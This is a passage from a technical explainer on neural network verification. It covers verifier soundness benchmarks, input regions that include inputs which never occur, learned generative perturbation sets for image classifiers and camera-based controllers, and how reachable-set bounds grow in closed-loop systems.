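| Wider version | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The last column counts all timed-out images as robust. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust.

### When the verifier itself is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the verifier is sound. A false bound can make the gap look small or even zero. If an attack finds a margin below the verifier's bound, the verifier must contain an error. The same test works at every neuron, where an observed pre-activation outside the outer interval also shows an error. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check of this kind that compares runs of the network on sampled inputs with the computed bounds.

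Such a check finds an error only if a sample exposes it. The competition has the same problem, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They count a tool's proof as wrong if another tool provides a valid counterexample, but a false proof earns full points if nobody finds one.

On the benchmark of small vision transformers, for example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may simply be better on these networks, but the competition results cannot confirm it.

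The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026, requiring the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. Earlier competitions allowed small violations, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Under the new rules, a tool still received full points if the network's output missed the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, but that counterexample could not refute another tool's proof.

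### Hidden counterexamples

A designer who builds a misclassified input into a network knows in advance that the network is not robust. The one-input network above could be used to test a verifier in this way, because any proof that it is robust must be wrong.

SoundnessBench applies this idea to larger networks. The α,β-CROWN team developed it after a 2024 proposal by Zhou and colleagues. Some of its problems contain counterexamples that standard gradient attacks rarely find. The 2026 version has 60 problems on a feed-forward network and a residual network, which both use ReLUs and other common operations.

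| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Five tools proved exactly 14 properties and none proved more, which suggests that the other 46 problems contain counterexamples. CORA left all 46 undecided. No relaxation could have proved a false property, so the gap on these problems does not show that CORA's relaxation is loose. The hard part for the tools was finding the counterexamples.

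A tool receives a penalty for a false proof, but also for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample. The published counts do not separate the two, so they do not show that NeuralSAT gave eight false proofs. The team that created the benchmark also entered the tool that found the most counterexamples.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 generated logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, as separate ReLU networks. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula, so the correct answers are known. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 problems, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties.

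Neither benchmark contains S-shaped activation functions, so neither would expose an error like the wrong endpoint in DualApp's printed formula. A sigmoid network with a hidden counterexample to the left of the inner interval could test for such an error. A more general remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output a proof for every property they report as verified. Checking the proof could reveal a mistake even if nobody had found a counterexample.

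## When the input region contains inputs that never occur

The methods described so far take the input region as given. If that region includes inputs that never occur in use, even the exact output interval is too wide, and tighter linear bounds or an exact solver cannot narrow it.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a network has two inputs that are always equal in use and lie between −1 and 1. A neuron with the pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂ then always receives 0. But if the specification lets x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] independently, z ranges over [−2, 2]. The verifier computes this interval exactly because z is linear in the inputs, so there is no relaxation error.

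Let the margin be 1 − max(0, z). It is always 1 in use, but it is −1 at the input (1, −1). An exact verifier would report this input as a counterexample because the network misclassifies it. Running the network on a false counterexample from a loose relaxation would rule it out, but here the run confirms the misclassification. Showing that the input never occurs requires knowing where x₁ and x₂ come from.

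Guided lines do not help either, because a sound bound must still cover (1, −1).

The specification has to change. One way is to add the constraint x₁ = x₂ to the linear program. Another is to describe the inputs by the quantity that varies, a single number t in [−1, 1]. A linear layer in front of the network can compute x₁ = t and x₂ = t, and back-substitution then gives z = t − t = 0. If the inputs may differ slightly, the layer can compute x₁ = t + s and x₂ = t − s with |s| ≤ 0.05, which gives z = 2s and the interval [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic would not give these tighter bounds, because it ignores the link between x₁ and x₂.

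The effect can be much larger on images. Suppose a neuron takes 784 pixels as input, half with weight w and half with weight −w. If a change in lighting shifts every pixel by the same amount, the pre-activation does not change. But the pre-activation can move by up to 784wε in either direction over the box in which each pixel varies independently by up to ε.

### Regions learned from data

The box around an image also leaves out changes that do occur, since fog or a slight rotation can change some pixels by far more than ε. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) points out that simple equations often cannot describe such changes. It instead uses regions learned from data, following *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020).

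The learned model is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its generator G takes a clean image x and a list of numbers called a latent code, and produces a changed version of the image. Two further networks compute the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x) of the codes that suit x. The region is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and treats the two as one network with input z, so the input region is again a simple ball. A successful proof means the classifier assigns the correct class to every image the generator produces from a code in this ball.

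Joining the networks brings back the problem of overestimated intervals. The generators end in a layer of sigmoids, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, which are now in the middle of the joined network. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues start with one upper and one lower line per sigmoid and use a solver to search the relaxed network for a violation. If the violation is not on the sigmoid curve, they add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it, and search again. They tested this on 100 sheared (slanted) MNIST digits for each pair of generator and classifier. For one pair, the largest δ they could prove averaged 0.104 with the lines alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with the added bounds.

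The next table gives the number of images, out of 100, that the full method proved robust within 20 minutes each.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image missing from these counts may still be robust, because the solver may have run out of time. The rows are also hard to compare, since δ is measured in standard deviations of the latent code, and one standard deviation can produce a different visible change for each generator.

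The regions are also small. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), which included the shear task as a benchmark, describes the region as a ball around the mean perturbation. If the codes have two dimensions and follow the model's assumed normal distribution, a ball of radius 0.1 contains only 0.5% of them and a ball of radius 0.5 contains 12%. These shares shrink as the number of dimensions grows. A proof at δ = 0.1 therefore covers only shears close to the average one.

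### A proof is only as good as the generator

A generator can produce images that never occur, and the verifier may then report violations that do not matter. It can also fail to produce images that do occur, which leaves them outside the proof. The second error is more dangerous, because a smaller region makes a proof easier to obtain.

Learned regions have some theoretical support. Wong and Kolter proved that, if the training loss is low enough, a real changed image lies, with high probability, within a small distance β of an image generated from a code of limited size. The classifier could still treat these two images differently, but a verifier could account for this by also allowing any change of size up to β to every generated image. The verifier's proof would still cover the real image only with high probability, and only if the training loss is low enough, which Wu, Tagomori and colleagues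 acknowledge may not be true in practice.

They suggest that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the suggestion. A person can look at a counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is useful, but it does not help with the more dangerous error, because a successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect.

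### Generated images in place of a camera

The same idea can be used to verify controllers that steer by camera. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established mathematical description of all the images that such a system might encounter. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

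Their controller keeps an aircraft near the centre of a runway. The generator computes an 8 × 16 pixel image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables, so the joined network has 4 inputs instead of 128. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. For all images the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway unless it starts near the edge and points outwards or has a large heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it comes close to the centre within 16 seconds.

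The distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce measures how well the generator covers real images. This test showed that one generator had learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so it was replaced with a better one. But the test cannot reveal conditions missing from the training data, which all came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

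They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because the generator often produced images with artefacts near the ends of the wider range. The change hardly affected the distances to the training images. The region depends on judgement, because nothing in the physical system determines where the range of a latent variable should end.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that such ranges are usually too wide and include many images the camera would never take. Their model has no latent variables and produces one image per state. On four control tasks, the computed bounds on how well the system meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But part of this gain may come from leaving out real variation, because a real camera can record different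 images in the same state.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make this criticism in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They keep the variation but tie each latent variable to a physical quantity such as the lighting, so the region is a box of physical conditions that a person can interpret. For an emergency braking task with colour images, their model scored 0.823 for structural similarity to unseen frames, while a GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. All the frames came from a simulator, and Akinwande et al. note that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces.

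Their region still contains sequences of images that are unlikely to occur. The verifier allows the conditions to change independently at every time step, 20 times per second, while the simulated runs used for training kept them fixed. The lighting at successive steps corresponds to x₁ and x₂ in the example of the two equal inputs. The result is sound for constant lighting, but it must also cover flickering lighting.

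### How the set of reachable states grows

A controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state determines the controller's next input. To prove that a car never hits an obstacle, the verifier computes the set of states the system can reach at each time step and checks that none of them is unsafe. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the exact sets as intractable for nonlinear systems with neural network controllers, so verifiers compute larger sets that contain them. Each larger set becomes the input region for the next step, so from the second step on, the region can contain states that the system never reaches.

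Suppose a system has one state variable x, which starts in [−1, 1]. At each step the controller outputs u = x/2 and the new state is x − u, so the true range halves. If the verifier computes the range of u, which is [−0.5, 0.5], and subtracts it from the range of x as if the two were independent, it gets [−1.5, 1.5] after the first step. After five steps, the computed range is about [−7.6, 7.6], while the true range is about [−0.03, 0.03].

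Linear bounds on u in terms of x avoid this error, since x − x/2 simplifies to x/2. But verifiers often store the set between steps as a box, which discards the relations between state variables. If each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, a square with side 2 returns to its original position after eight steps. Replacing the rotated square with the tightest box around it after each step multiplies the side by √2 each time, so the computed square has side 32 after eight steps.

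The verifier can keep these relations by bounding several steps at once. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between running a one-step computation T times and running it once over T connected copies of the system, which gives the verifier a network T times as deep. The verifier can also use more detailed sets than boxes. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets for certain ReLU controllers, but their complexity grows with the total number of unstable ReLUs over all time steps, so the paper also offers a version that relaxes some ReLUs to keep the complexity below a chosen limit.

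The verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states, computing a set that contains every state that could lead to a collision in the remaining time. If the forward set at some intermediate step does not overlap with this backward set, the system is safe and the verifier can stop propagating the forward set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions for controllers that read the state directly, and Akinwande and colleagues extended the combination to controllers that use cameras.

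They tested it on the braking task, with 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues (2025), who had the best previous method.

| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
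| Physical latent variables, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows use the same camera model, so the difference between them comes from the verification method. All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided turned out to be safe, so nearly all were undecided because of loose bounds, not real collisions. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe. Bounding several steps at once decided only three, and the paper does not settle why.

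In the last row, the method had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. The controller in that row also processes images with a simpler network than the original benchmark's, because the original's attention layers are harder to bound tightly.

### How simulated runs guide the splitting

Splitting the input region into smaller cells also reduces the overestimate. In the one-variable system, 20 equal cells reduce the computed range after one step from [−1.5, 1.5] to [−0.55, 0.55], even if the verifier treats x and u as independent. But most of these cells cannot affect the ends of the range, so splitting them is wasted work.

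Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, use simulations to decide which cells to split:

1. Run the network on a number of inputs and record the interval between the smallest and largest value of each output.
2. Compute an outer interval for every cell with interval arithmetic.
3. If a cell's outer intervals lie inside the simulated ones, leave the cell alone. Otherwise, halve it, until the cells reach a chosen minimum width.

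The rule works because the final outer interval has to contain the simulated one anyway. Suppose simulations of one step of the small system reached [−0.49, 0.49]. The cell [0, 0.25] gives the outer interval [−0.125, 0.25], which lies inside the simulated interval, so splitting the cell would not improve the result. The cell [0.75, 1] gives [0.25, 0.625], which extends past 0.49, so the verifier splits it. If the simulations cover little of the real interval, the verifier splits more cells than necessary, but the result remains sound.

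Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from two joint angles. With 1,000 simulations, the method computed the output range in 0.14 seconds using 397 cells. A uniform grid needed 4.4 seconds and 16,384 cells to compute the same range.

The printed algorithm has an error that could make the result unsound. It removes a cell from its list before examining it, and if the cell is already at the minimum width, the algorithm stops without putting the cell back. The final set is then missing that cell's outputs. An implementation can fix this by adding the cell's outer intervals to the result before stopping.

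For a closed loop, Xiang and colleagues repeat the method at every time step and use an existing tool to compute how the physical system moves between steps. In their example, a car with a neural network controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. No state in the computed set violates the required distance during the five seconds they examined, which proves that the modelled cars are safe for that period.

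The simulations that guide the splitting draw their inputs from the current outer set, so they cannot measure how loose that set has become. In the one-variable system, the state after one step is always in [−0.5, 0.5], but the verifier would simulate inputs from [−1.5, 1.5] and get controller outputs up to 0.75. The largest output that can occur at that step is 0.25.

Measuring the looseness over several steps requires simulations that start from the original region and follow the whole loop. Xiang and colleagues plotted 100 such runs inside the computed set for the two cars. As with a single neuron, the gap between the runs and the edge of the set is an upper bound on how loose the set is, but they did not report the size of the gap.

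Geng and colleagues use simulated runs to distinguish two reasons a cell may remain undecided. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so even an exact verifier could not give one answer for all of it. The method splits a mixed cell along the estimated boundary between them. A loose cell has only safe or only unsafe states, but the computed set is too wide to show this. For loose cells, the method chooses the state variable whose split most changes the controller's actions in simulation. The variable with the widest range may be a poor choice, because a small change in another variable can alter the image more.

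On a cart-pole balancing task with four state variables, this left 8.18% of the starting region undecided, compared with 21.88% for halving every variable under the same time limit. The estimates only determine where to split, so an error in them cannot cause a false proof about the modelled system.

### Constraints and assumptions

A narrower region is justified if something other than past observations guarantees that inputs stay inside it. For example, pixel values cannot be negative, and x₁ = x₂ always holds if the software copies one sensor reading into both inputs. A soundly computed set of reachable states is also a valid region if the model of the physical system and its disturbances is correct.

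If x₁ and x₂ instead come from two separate sensors that have always agreed, x₁ = x₂ is an assumption. A fault in one sensor could produce (1, −1), and so could an attacker who controls one. Regions learned from data are also assumptions, however many images they were learned from. They can be reasonable for fog or changing light if the training data resemble the conditions of use.

If an attacker can change individual pixels, the box around the image is a better input region than one limited to images that normally occur. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues likewise describe norm balls as useful against malicious threats. For the taxiing controller, Katz, Corso and colleagues mention earlier work that found sequences of image noise that could steer an aircraft off the runway. Their own proof does not rule out such attacks, because it covers only images from the generator.

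The system can enforce some assumptions by checking inputs during operation. For example, it could compare x₁ with x₂ and switch to a safe fallback, such as braking, whenever they differ. For a learned region, it would have to check that the generator can produce each new camera image, which requires a search over the latent variables for every frame. Real images rarely match a generated one exactly, so the system would have to accept images within some distance of a generated one, and the proof would have to cover all of those too.
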